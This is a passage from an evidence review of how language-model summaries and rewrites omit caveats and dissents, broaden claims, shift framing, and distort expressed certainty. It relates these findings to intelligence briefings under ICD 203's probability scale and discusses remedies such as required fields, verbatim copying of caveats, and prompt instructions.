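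One way around the problem is to learn the list from past practice. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this with the records of 5,000 hospital stays. A model compared the 2.9 million sentences in those records with the doctors' own discharge summaries, which reflected about 6% of the sentences directly and another 30% indirectly, and left out the rest. A small program then learned to predict which sentences of a new record a doctor would include. To check a machine summary, the program picks the 100 sentences it ranks as most likely to be included, a language model looks for each one in the summary, and the missing ones go to a clinician as possible omissions.

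In a blind trial on 25 stays, two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each summary. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when GPT-5-mini judged what was important. A check cost a few cents and took less than 20 seconds on average, so it would be fast enough for most crises.

An intelligence agency could train a language model on its archive of old briefings, but the model would also learn the briefers' bad habits. If they regularly cut dissents to save space, it would learn to leave them out too. An archive from mostly quiet years would contain few examples of what a minister needs on the tenth day of a nuclear crisis.

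In medicine, omissions seem to be more common than hallucinations. Lin and colleagues cite one evaluation in which clinicians found 46 omissions and five hallucinations in 147 machine-written chart summaries. In another, 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. The gap is much larger in the first evaluation, perhaps because the two groups of clinicians had different ideas about what belongs in a summary.

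A second model is also less reliable at catching omissions than at catching inventions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking clinical notes are better at judging what a note contains than at noticing what it lacks. The paper acknowledges that independent clinicians have not yet confirmed its omission labels, so this finding, too, depends on who decided what should be included.

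### Caveats disappear before headlines

A short summary has to leave out most of a long source, but a model could in principle cut headlines and caveats in equal proportion. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group that built the editing loop) tested whether this happens with company reports. They had GPT-5.4-mini condense 300 management discussions from quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American firms, to a few bullet points each, about 4% of the original length.

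They then split the filings into single facts and sorted these into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context meant the caveats, comparisons and offsetting signals a reader needs to interpret a headline. It made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Summaries of the calls lost less context, because the calls are shorter and more of the original fits into the same number of bullets.

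To see whether this mattered, the researchers had two other models read either the source or the summary and decide whether the company's prospects looked good, bad or neutral. The decision differed between source and summary for 31.5% of the filings and 24.9% of the calls. Some of that is noise, because the same models' decisions also changed in 7.0% and 5.7% of cases when they read the source again. The researchers then added facts back to the summaries that had changed a decision. Restoring missing context brought back the original decision for 37% of these filings, compared with 16 to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts.

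This is the best evidence that leaving out caveats changes decisions even when every remaining statement is accurate. Its main weakness is that the decision-makers were models, and relatively small ones. A minister might ask about a missing caveat, or might assume there wasn't one. Filings are also much longer than most cables, so a staff that condenses one short report to a third of its length will lose less than these figures suggest. But a staff that condenses a dozen long assessments onto a page is in a similar position to GPT-5.4-mini.

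Summaries from some models pushed the decisions towards optimism and summaries from others towards pessimism, so an office that changes its model supplier may change the slant of its briefings without noticing.

None of this evidence measures what happens to a formal dissent. The closest evidence is earlier work that Lee and colleagues cite, which found that summaries of opinions amplified the majority's view and weakened the minority's. A dissent in an intelligence report differs from the many views scattered through reviews and opinion pieces because it is a single labelled sentence. The label should make it easier to keep, but a model that ranks sentences by how much of the source they represent would probably cut it.

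### Claims that grow wider

A model can also drop a caveat by broadening the claim it qualified. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three kinds of broad claim, each with an equivalent in the invented report.

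| Kind of broad claim | Example from science | Equivalent in the invented report |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, with no number or limit on the group | "Parental warmth is protective" | "Mobile missile units have left garrison", for two units |
| Present tense for a past result | "The treatment is effective", for "was effective in this study" | "Cloud is blocking imagery", for "blocked imagery for 36 hours" |
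| Advice in place of description | "CBT should be recommended", for "patients benefit from CBT" | "No change of alert is needed", for "unlikely to be preparing for use" |

Two specialists coded each text as "generalised" if its conclusions contained at least one of these, and as "restricted" otherwise. A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, recoded 100 of them, and agreement was high, from 0.79 to 0.95. For each model, Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the number of generalised originals from the number of generalised summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 were generalised, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, so the model overgeneralised in 45% of cases.

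For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was between 26 and 73%, depending on the model and the instruction. For the Claude models it was between −1 and 20%. The negative value means one of them produced slightly fewer generalised conclusions than the abstracts had. Six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the originals to generalise. Peters, quoted in Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, says the differences were often subtle.

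One version of the instruction, which asked the model not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The rate rose from 26 to 67% for DeepSeek but fell from 11 to 4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that naming the mistake may make it more likely, as when people try not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested this. A briefing office should test its standard instruction on its own model before relying on it.

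At the lowest randomness setting, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at a typical setting, so a low setting may reduce this particular error.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the most detailed criticism, Grawitch accepts that the wording drifted but doubts that this is always a fault. Abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a scientific paper, and the same scientists go much further in their discussion sections. Readers also expect a summary to help them make sense of the findings. The coding can't separate an exaggeration from an inference most experts would accept, and Peters and Chin-Yee say they did not judge whether the broader claims were true.

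This is a fair point about science journalism. It is weaker for full articles, which include the discussion sections, because model summaries of those articles had 6.7 times the odds of a generalised conclusion. It barely applies to intelligence reports. Agencies may have argued at length over whether to write "two units" or "units", and a summariser that loosens the wording overrides their agreement. Inferences from background knowledge raise a similar problem. *Generics in science communication* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its reading of a general claim by citing established findings or consensus, which may be appropriate for a settled question in medicine but not for a missile unit's movements this week.

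The age of the models is a bigger problem, because nobody appears to have repeated the study on models from 2026. Grawitch tried the three instructions on ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using Peters and Chin-Yee's own article as the source, and the generalisations did not reliably appear. He calls the test anecdotal, and one article is too little evidence to show that newer models no longer overgeneralise. Still, the 26 to 73% range should not be read as a current error rate.

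### Figures, dates and issuers

The situation reports that humanitarian organisations write after disasters are more like an operations centre's output than journal articles are. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, compared 121 of these reports, from five disasters, with 261 written by two DeepSeek models. Kumar listed 15 topics that professional reports cover, such as casualties, food and access constraints, with a model doing much of the initial sorting. Other models then gave each report a score of 1 for each topic that was present, 0.5 for each that was partly present and 0 for each that was absent.

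When Gemini 3.7 Flash scored reports on Cyclone Idai, which hit southern Africa in 2019, those from the best combination of model and instruction averaged 0.827 and the human reports averaged 0.821. That difference is well within the margin of error, and the other three scoring models gave the human reports higher scores. These results suggest that the machine reports covered nearly the same topics as the human ones.

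The machine reports did much worse on the contents. For the three disasters with the most usable data, they reproduced between 5.4 and 11.0% of the figures in official reports from the same day, and between 12.5 and 52.1% of the figures for the dead, injured and missing. Kumar also scored provenance, meaning whether each report gave its date, issuing organisation, place in a series and authority. The human reports scored higher in all 12 combinations of disaster and scoring model, by 0.20 to 0.46 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

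Most of this gap is little evidence about the models themselves, because they had only social media posts to work from. They received at most 400 English-language posts for each day, and most official figures did not appear in that day's posts. An exact search found 14 to 20% of the official figures there, but 21 of the 25 matches checked by hand were coincidences. The models largely passed on what they had, since 85 to 90% of the figures in their reports appeared in the posts. A social media post also isn't an official document, so it can't supply a report's issuer or serial number.

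Cables carry dates and issuers, so a model that condenses them should do better on provenance than these models did, though how much better is unknown. Someone who checks only that a draft has a section on every expected topic will still pass a report that lacks nine-tenths of the official numbers. Common automatic measures wouldn't reveal this either. On all three disasters, reports that scored higher on BERTScore, a measure of similarity to professional reports, tended to cover fewer of the topics.

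Kumar points out that his list of topics omits the hedging of unconfirmed figures. Professional reports do hedge them, but the sorting scattered these passages over several small groups and none reached the final list. A report could therefore give "up to 200 feared dead" as "200 dead" without losing a point for coverage.

### Emphasis and order

Omissions also change the emphasis of what remains. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, and used GPT-4o-mini to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from its source's in 21.86% of cases.

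That average makes the problem look worse than it is. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral, and summaries of the news interviews hardly ever turned a positive source negative or a negative one positive. Models softened a negative interview to neutral (9 to 13% of cases) more often than they hardened a neutral one to negative (7 to 9%). The models were also small or old, and one, Phi-3-mini, changed the label of more than a third of the product reviews. Without it, the average would be about 19%.

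Alessa and colleagues also measured whether summaries favoured the opening of a source. They divided each source into thirds and found that 5.94% of summaries matched the first third clearly better than the middle. A good summary of some texts should favour the opening, because the writer put the main point there. Intelligence reports usually put the main point first too, but they tend to put doubts and dissents at the end. In the invented report, a summary that favours the opening keeps the missile units and omits the dissenting agency.

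Sentiment is a crude guide to framing, which means presenting facts so that one interpretation stands out. A draft may correctly report that two missile units left garrison but describe them as "slipping out", which suggests concealment. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) looked for this kind of wording in 15,499 one-sentence summaries that 27 models wrote of BBC articles. In one example, the human writer reported that shops in South Africa had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers, and the model wrote of "a growing scandal".

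Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert labelled 320 summaries by hand, which showed that 77.8% of those with a "framed" vote really were framed, along with 16.3% of those without one. Pastorino and Moosavi corrected for these errors:

> Estimated framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted not framed

The estimate always falls between 16.3% and 77.8%, whatever the summaries are like, so it is better for comparing models than as an absolute rate. Several large models, including GPT-4 and Claude models of that generation, framed more often than the BBC's own writers. For political news, nearly all of them exceeded the human rate of about 53%. Models with extra training on the BBC's summaries framed less often, by 8 to 19 percentage points, which suggests that training on a house style could also help a briefing office.

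The labels don't record which way a summary leans, so these results can't show whether the models would make an adversary look more or less threatening. The experiments on decisions separately address how readers respond to such wording.

### Do people leave out less?

The measurements above mean little without a human comparison, because duty officers also drop caveats. Peters and Chin-Yee compared model summaries of 100 medical articles with experts' summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of containing a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for the model summaries as for the expert ones. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the expert summaries had generalised, for instance, the figure for the models would be about 55%, because the odds would rise from 0.25 to 1.21.

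That comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but left out the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, and a press office would probably have generalised more.

Another comparison with specialists was much closer. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) had each of ten doctors write 200 to 300 words on one clinical question. Three models (a Claude Sonnet model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) answered the same questions after searching the medical literature. Each doctor then scored the four summaries for each of five questions that other doctors had answered, without knowing who had written them, taking off a point for each flaw.

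| Author | Correctness | Completeness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 9.14 | 8.86 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet | 9.12 | 8.40 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 6.12 |

No difference between Sonnet and the specialists was statistically significant, but a study of only ten questions could easily miss a real one. The specialists' lead over Sonnet was negligible for correctness and larger for completeness and usefulness. The reviewers preferred the specialist's summary in 26 of 50 cases and correctly identified it as the specialist's in 32.

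The reviewers' comments help explain their preference. They valued judgement on disputed points, such as a warning that it was too early for a firm conclusion, and one praised a writer for interpreting the data as a clinician would. They also complained when a summary lacked details from the body of a paper. The models had been given only abstracts, so part of their disadvantage came from the input, as it did in Kumar's study. The reviewers didn't always prefer the specialist's answer, and one thought GPT-4o's was more useful because it gave dosing ranges.

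The summaries date from early 2025, and current models may well do better. The doctors had on average more than 20 years of experience and knew that colleagues would judge the result, so they set a high standard. The evidence shows that machine summaries are not always cruder than human ones, but it doesn't show that they are as good at keeping a doubt that a specialist would consider essential.

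### Keeping the caveats in

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which kinds of content to keep. Lee and colleagues changed their instruction to require, in the same number of bullets, the comparison, caveat or offsetting signal needed to interpret each point. They tested this instruction against several alternatives and counted how often the decision changed.

| Method | Filings | Investor calls |
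|---|---|---|
| Reading the source again, no summary | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain instruction | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summarising in sections and joining the results | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Asking for caveats and context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Merging summaries by two models | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Choosing between two models' intact drafts, after checking both against the source | 19.5% | 19.9% |

An instruction to include context removed about a third of the changed decisions for the filings and hardly lengthened the summaries. It described what a good summary should contain, whereas the instruction that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee told the models in general terms to avoid inaccuracies. The two studies used different models and measures, so the comparison only suggests that describing the desired content works better, but writing instructions that way takes no extra effort.

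Summarising section by section made almost no difference for the filings and did worse than the plain instruction for the calls, even though it forces the model to read to the end, where the dissent is. Alessa and colleagues tried a version that gave the beginning, middle and end equal space. With one small Llama model, the summaries of product reviews matched the whole text better, but the share that favoured the beginning rose from 7.0% to 15.1%. Summarising by section can also separate a caveat from the claim it limits. If the exercise announcement is in one section and the missile movement in another, the model summarises them separately and may not connect them.

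Required fields deal with the connection better. The office gives the model a form and has it fill in every line:

| Field | Entry for the invented report |
|---|---|
| Event | Two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday |
| Judgement | Unlikely (20 to 45%) to be preparing for use |
| Other explanation | Exercise announced in May; source of the announcement not given |
| Gaps in the evidence | No imagery for 36 hours because of cloud; confidence low |
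| Dissent | One agency judges preparation likely; reasons not given |
| Issuer and time | Not given |

The form shows an omission as an empty line and draws attention to what the source report itself lacks. The last entry should send someone back to the original message. Some indirect evidence suggests that forms help with coverage. The machine reports that did best on Cyclone Idai came from a model that Kumar had given the 15 topics as headings. Headings with little or no text under them added little to its score, which fell only from 0.827 to 0.824 when empty or nearly empty sections were discounted.

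A form can't supply what the source doesn't contain, though. One of Kumar's headings was for the report's date and issuer, and the machine reports still fell short on that in every comparison. A model that has to fill in a line may also invent an entry. The form therefore needs separate entries for "the source reports that no one dissented" and "the source doesn't mention whether anyone dissented". A reader would treat these very differently, and a model with only one blank to fill will probably merge them.

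The strictest remedy is to have the office's software, rather than the model, copy the sentences on confidence and dissent word for word from the source report into the briefing draft. A model asked to quote them might change a word. None of these studies tests this remedy directly, but one detail from the financial experiments supports it. In preliminary trials, Lee and colleagues let a model edit the drafts it was comparing, and the edits tended to break the context that the drafts had preserved. They then restricted the model to choosing a draft without editing it.

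Copying caveats works only if the source marks them, or if an analyst does so before the report goes out. A copied dissent must also appear with the majority judgement, because on its own it would mislead as badly as the two-sentence extract about the missile units did. Copying also takes up space. In the invented report, the sentences on confidence and dissent come to 17 words. If the official's page has room for only 15 words on the subject, they won't fit, and someone on the staff has to decide whether to give the item more space or leave the minister without the caveats.

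## How rewriting changes the certainty of a judgement

A rewrite can also keep a caveat but weaken it. Suppose a model changes "They are unlikely (20 to 45%) to be preparing for use" to "They do not appear to be preparing for use". An editor who checks that every item is still there may well approve the sentence. But the minister no longer learns that the chance could be as high as 45%, and will probably guess a lower number.

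The American agencies have written rules for such words, which makes it possible to say exactly what a rewrite has changed.

### The American scale

The rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies. An analytic product that puts a probability into words must use one of these two sets:

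| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5 to 20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20 to 45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45 to 55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55 to 80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80 to 95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95 to 99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The scale has no word for 0 or 100%, so a rewrite that turns a judgement into a flat statement expresses a certainty that the scale doesn't include. The bands are also wide. In the invented report, the majority's "unlikely" and the dissenting agency's "likely" could mean 45 and 55%, which barely differ, or 20 and 80%.

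Analysts should also explain how confident they are in the basis for a judgement. Their confidence depends on their reasoning, the amount and quality of their sources, and how well they understand the subject. Confidence is separate from likelihood. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and low confidence in an estimate that another event has a 5% chance of happening.

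If a product gives a confidence level, it must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. The invented report obeys this rule, but a model that has to cut it to fifteen words will tend to break it:

> Two missile units left garrison; preparation for use is unlikely, though analysts have low confidence.

A reader could take the last four words as further doubt that the units are preparing, or as doubt about the judgement "unlikely", which would have the opposite effect. The second reading is the intended one. The evidence is thin, and the estimate could change a lot when the cloud clears.

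People confused probability with confidence long before language models existed. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction was one of the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. Congress responded in 2004 with a law on how agencies express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive followed in 2007. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) cites research in which American analysts used probability words to express confidence in their conclusions.

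The directive is still on ODNI's list, *Intelligence Community Directives*. Amendments since 2015 concern analysts' training and the official who hears their complaints, and the current text contains the scale above. The Defense Intelligence Agency's latest guidance on judging an army's will to fight also tells analysts to follow the directive, according to ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance*. The directive binds the intelligence agencies, but does not obviously bind the aide who turns their reports into a page for the minister. It doesn't mention AI, but one of its principles applies well to machine rewriting: accuracy includes the customer receiving the message that the analyst meant to send.

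### How often models change the certainty

The best evidence on whether models preserve that message comes from science and medicine. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of which they picked for their uncertain wording. The models paraphrased every sentence, and also rewrote the findings in the style of *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences for patients.

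Certainty distortion is a change in how sure a text sounds when the rewrite was supposed to keep the meaning. If c is the certainty that a sentence expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is:

> δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The distortion rate is the share of sentences for which δ is not zero.

Nobody can read c directly off a sentence. Belem and colleagues tried existing programs that score one sentence at a time, but these scored almost any firm sentence near the maximum. One gave "suggested the importance" 0.997 and "strongly support the importance" 0.999. They therefore showed GPT-5.4-mini the original and the rewrite side by side, without saying which was which, and asked whether one sounded clearly or slightly more confident, or whether there was no clear difference. They asked again with the order reversed, and treated contradictory answers as no difference.

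As a check on this judge, 129 people compared 240 pairs of the same kind. They agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model predicted the average human view better than a typical individual did, with a correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34, but this is a modest achievement when readers agree so little. The low agreement also suggests that an analyst and a minister may disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain.

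An earlier version of the judge went through a second test, on sentences that other models had edited to be more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 of each. It caught 91 of the increases and 99 of the decreases. But it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs that should have been equal, nine of them as increases. A few of those may be real, since people found these pairs hard too. If 13% is the false-alarm rate and the judge catches about 95% of real changes, a rough correction would be:

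> True rate ≈ (measured rate − 0.13) ÷ (0.95 − 0.13)

These are the measured rates, in per cent, before any correction:

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, for patients | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
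| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

The correction would lower the range of averages from 30–49% to 21–44%. The lowest figure in the table, 12.5%, is about what the judge would report if every rewrite were perfect.

Many of the changes are small and easy to miss. In one, a heart that "appears top normal in size" became "a normal size". In another, a cloudy area "concerning for pneumonia" became one "indicating a strong likelihood of pneumonia", a probability that the radiologist had not given.

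The instructions probably explain part of the high rate for scientific findings. The prompt for paraphrasing findings, unlike the one for single X-ray sentences, included an instruction to avoid copying phrases, which makes it hard to keep a hedge unchanged. Another possible explanation, suggested by Belem and colleagues, is that models have learned familiar, confident ways to state general scientific claims but have no information about a particular patient's lungs. By that reasoning, results for a report on what two missile units did on Tuesday should be closer to those for X-ray reports, but this is a guess because the study tested no intelligence text.

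Human writers change the certainty too. When Belem and colleagues applied the same judge to published news sentences about these findings, it found a change in 23.9%, compared with 44 to 75% for the models' news versions. The comparison was not controlled, because the journalists had different instructions, knew more than one sentence about the research and were writing whole articles. The researchers also used only findings whose published version other readers had rated a close match, which may have removed some of the worst human rewrites. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that the models are simply copying the average habits of science journalists.

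### Which way the certainty moves

Most of the five models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually 1.5 to 2 times as often. On the scientific findings, however, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. The judge's false alarms also included more increases than decreases, nine to four. These are too few to account for the pattern, but they are a reason to treat a ratio of 1.5 with caution.

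The strongest evidence of a bias towards certainty is that four of the five models made 50 to 75% of the least certain findings sound surer, but weakened only 20 to 50% of the most certain ones. Some movement in both directions would be expected, because sentences at either extreme have more room to move towards the middle. Nearly every key judgement in an intelligence report is hedged, so the 50 to 75% range is more relevant to a briefing office.

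Larger models didn't solve the problem. Belem and colleagues ran bigger versions from three families on the news task and the X-ray paraphrases. Subtracting the increases from the total gives the decreases, and the two together tell a less simple story than the overall rates (all in per cent):

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-rays: raised | X-rays: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 31.0 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
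| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9 | 19.6 | 15.5 | 3.1 |

GPT-5.4 lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it when writing news, but raised it almost six times as often as it lowered it when paraphrasing X-ray sentences. The direction evidently depends on the kind of text as well as the model. A briefing for a minister is a different kind of text, and these results don't show whether GPT-5.4 would more often raise or lower certainty there. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest overall rates, 39.5% and 11.1%, but it was also the judge, so its judgements may have been biased towards its own output. This is less likely because a different measuring program ranked the three GPT models in the same order.

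Shortening has some effect, because a model can save words by cutting "may" or "the evidence suggests". Shorter rewrites raised certainty more often. But several models also made 45 to 55% of the news sentences sound more certain when the length changed by no more than one word, so a generous word limit won't prevent the problem.

Making a model always choose the most probable word may not stop it from overstating certainty. In the experiments of Peters and Chin-Yee, a low randomness setting greatly reduced overgeneralised conclusions but increased distortion of certainty by 9 to 20% across the models, mostly by raising certainty further. An office can't assume that a setting which reduces one error will reduce the other.

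### Whole documents and repeated rewrites

Staff rarely ask a model to rewrite just one sentence. Belem and colleagues also tested longer texts, giving the same five models 500 complete abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports. They matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output and compared the certainty of the two. Certainty changed much less often, in 15 to 25% of claims for the abstracts and 2 to 5% of sentences for the medical reports. In the abstracts, increases still outnumbered decreases by at least three to one for every model.

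These lower figures are closer to a briefing office's work and deserve at least as much attention as the 75% in the study's abstract. They are also less reliable, because nobody has checked the matching step against human judgements to the same standard, and the figures don't count caveats that the model leaves out, since there is nothing to compare them with. Most sentences in an X-ray report are plain observations with little uncertainty to distort, whereas a minister's briefing consists largely of judgements.

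As with invented claims, low error rates add up over a page. If a page carries one key judgement from each of twelve reports and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one judgement has changed in certainty is about 22% at an error rate of 2% per judgement, 46% at 5%, and 86% at 15%, the lowest rate for abstracts.

A briefing chain may also rewrite the same judgement several times. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase its own output five times, comparing each result with the original sentence. Most of the change in certainty for scientific findings came in the first round, but increases for X-ray sentences kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one round and 40% after five, while the share it had lowered hardly grew. If each round had independently raised a fifth of the remaining sentences,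 the total would have reached 67%, so some sentences seem less likely than others to be made more certain.

The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many uncertain expressions per hundred words as the scientific findings did, so a model has more of them to remove each time it rewrites the text. Belem and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation. Intelligence reports also contain many uncertain expressions.

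### Certainty can calm as well as alarm

It is tempting to assume that a model which overstates certainty will make crises look worse. Four rewrites of the invented report show why that doesn't follow:

| Original | Rewrite | Expressed certainty | Effect on the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: unlikely to be preparing | "The units are not preparing for use" | Up | Calmer |
| Dissent: preparation likely | "One agency says the units are preparing" | Up | More alarmed |
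| Majority: unlikely to be preparing | "The units may be preparing for use" | Down | More alarmed |
| Dissent: preparation likely | "One agency does not rule out preparation" | Down | Calmer |

The first rewrite, "not preparing", is probably the most dangerous, because people are unlikely to question reassuring news in the middle of the night. Suppose the minister would call the other capital if the chance of preparation were above 10%. The analysts' estimate of 20 to 45% justifies the call, but "not preparing" gives no reason to make it. If the minister learns an hour later that the dissenting agency has new images, the news will look like a sudden escalation, even though the analysts' original estimate had allowed for preparation.

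The third rewrite is easy to defend because it is literally true that something with a 30% chance may happen. But "may" isn't on the directive's scale and could mean 2% or 70%. The rewrite also shifts the emphasis from the majority's doubt to the threat.

An office can't tell from a distortion rate which of these it is getting. To find out, someone has to record which claim changed and whether it became more or less certain.

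### What a confident tone is worth

A human briefer's hesitation usually depends partly on how well the briefer knows the material. This link is weak in language models. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) reviews earlier tests in which models gave their own explanations an average confidence of 94%, whether the explanations were good or bad. It also cites work from 2025 which found that models used hedging words with considerable inconsistency. Some of the models in those tests are old, but a reader still has little reason to treat a firm sentence in a machine draft as a sign that it is correct.

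Their own experiment tested an easier task, putting a known probability into words. They gave nine models 100 sampled estimates of the chance of an event, such as a flood or a patient having cancer. Each model had to choose one of seven expressions for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. A model scored 1 if it used every expression and always in the right order.

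GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood and always gave the same answer to the same question. For uncertainty it scored only 0.37, and no model scored above 0.40. Most models, including GPT-5.4, kept to middling phrases such as "somewhat certain". Giving the models the summary statistics directly made no difference, so the difficulty seems to be choosing the words, not doing the arithmetic.

The uncertainty score makes the models look worse than they are. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the estimates instead of the amount of data behind them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Even the widest sets of estimates in the test had a standard deviation of only about seven percentage points, so calling them all "somewhat certain" was defensible. A model also loses points for never using "completely uncertain", even if none of the estimates warrant that label.

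The difference between the two scores still resembles the directive's distinction between likelihood and confidence. On this evidence, a staff could reasonably use GPT-5.4 to check that "unlikely" goes with 20 to 45%, but should leave the sentence about confidence to an analyst. The staff would also have to tell the model which scale applies. On the UN climate panel's scale, which Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also used to check the models' choices, "unlikely" means 0 to 33%. A model that has learned from both kinds of report can use the word in a way that fits one scale but not the other.

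Nobody has established why models change the certainty of what they rewrite. One possibility is that a model strengthens claims it would endorse if asked, but Belem and colleagues tested this on the scientific findings and found no meaningful correlation. A second is that models pick up the conventions of each kind of writing, such as the confident verbs of science journalism. A third is that the changes come from the stage of training in which people rate a model's answers. Earlier research found that a preference for certain-sounding language appears after that stage, and that answers expressing doubt receive lower ratings. That research used question answering, so it doesn't show that the same training causes the changes in rewriting.

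### Corrections that change the meaning

An office worried about these effects might restrict the model to correcting grammar. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would edit analysts' drafts for clarity, which seems only slightly riskier. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of restriction on 86 essays about self-driving cars, which students had written in 2021 and revised after comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, with instructions ranging from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

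They measured the change with text embeddings, which represent each essay as a point in space so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short distance in many directions. The models' edits moved them further, and nearly all in the same direction, even when the instruction allowed only minimal edits.

In one essay arguing against the cars, a student wrote that the "perks" did not outweigh the "persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". When Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it removed "perhaps". It also reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that the country was not ready. The corrected text is grammatical, but its conclusion no longer follows, and someone reading quickly could miss both changes.

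Embeddings respond to style as well as meaning, so the distances overstate how much the arguments changed. The distances also don't measure certainty. The researchers gave the models an expert's comments, some of which asked for changes of content, along with an instruction to correct only the grammar. This conflict can't fully explain the changes, because they were larger when the researchers left the comments out.

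The same paper suggests that using a model can sometimes make writing more neutral instead of too sure. In an experiment with 100 people who wrote about whether money leads to happiness, those who relied heavily on a model produced about 69% more neutral essays than those who had no access to one. The heavy users had chosen to work that way, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with. Even so, an analyst who lets a model draft a dissent could end up with a text that no longer expresses the disagreement.

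The CIA also plans to have a model compare drafts with tradecraft standards, but this wouldn't catch most of these changes, because "very unlikely" complies with Directive 203 just as well as "unlikely" does. The software has to compare the draft with the source report to find the error.

### Instructions and locked words

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to keep the original certainty. Belem and colleagues added three sentences, one at a time, to their prompts for the scientific findings. The first asked the model to preserve the meaning, the second told it not to hallucinate, and the third was "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text." With all three, average distortion across the five models fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

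The third sentence mostly corrected the bias towards certainty. The share of paraphrases that sounded surer than the original fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, while the share that sounded less sure fell only from about 24% to 21%, so increases and decreases roughly balanced. That would help an office that cares about its average over a year, but not a minister who reads one altered sentence in a crisis. Allowing for the judge's false alarms as before, about a third of the sentences would still have changed. The instruction is easy to add and every office should use it, but it can't be the only safeguard.

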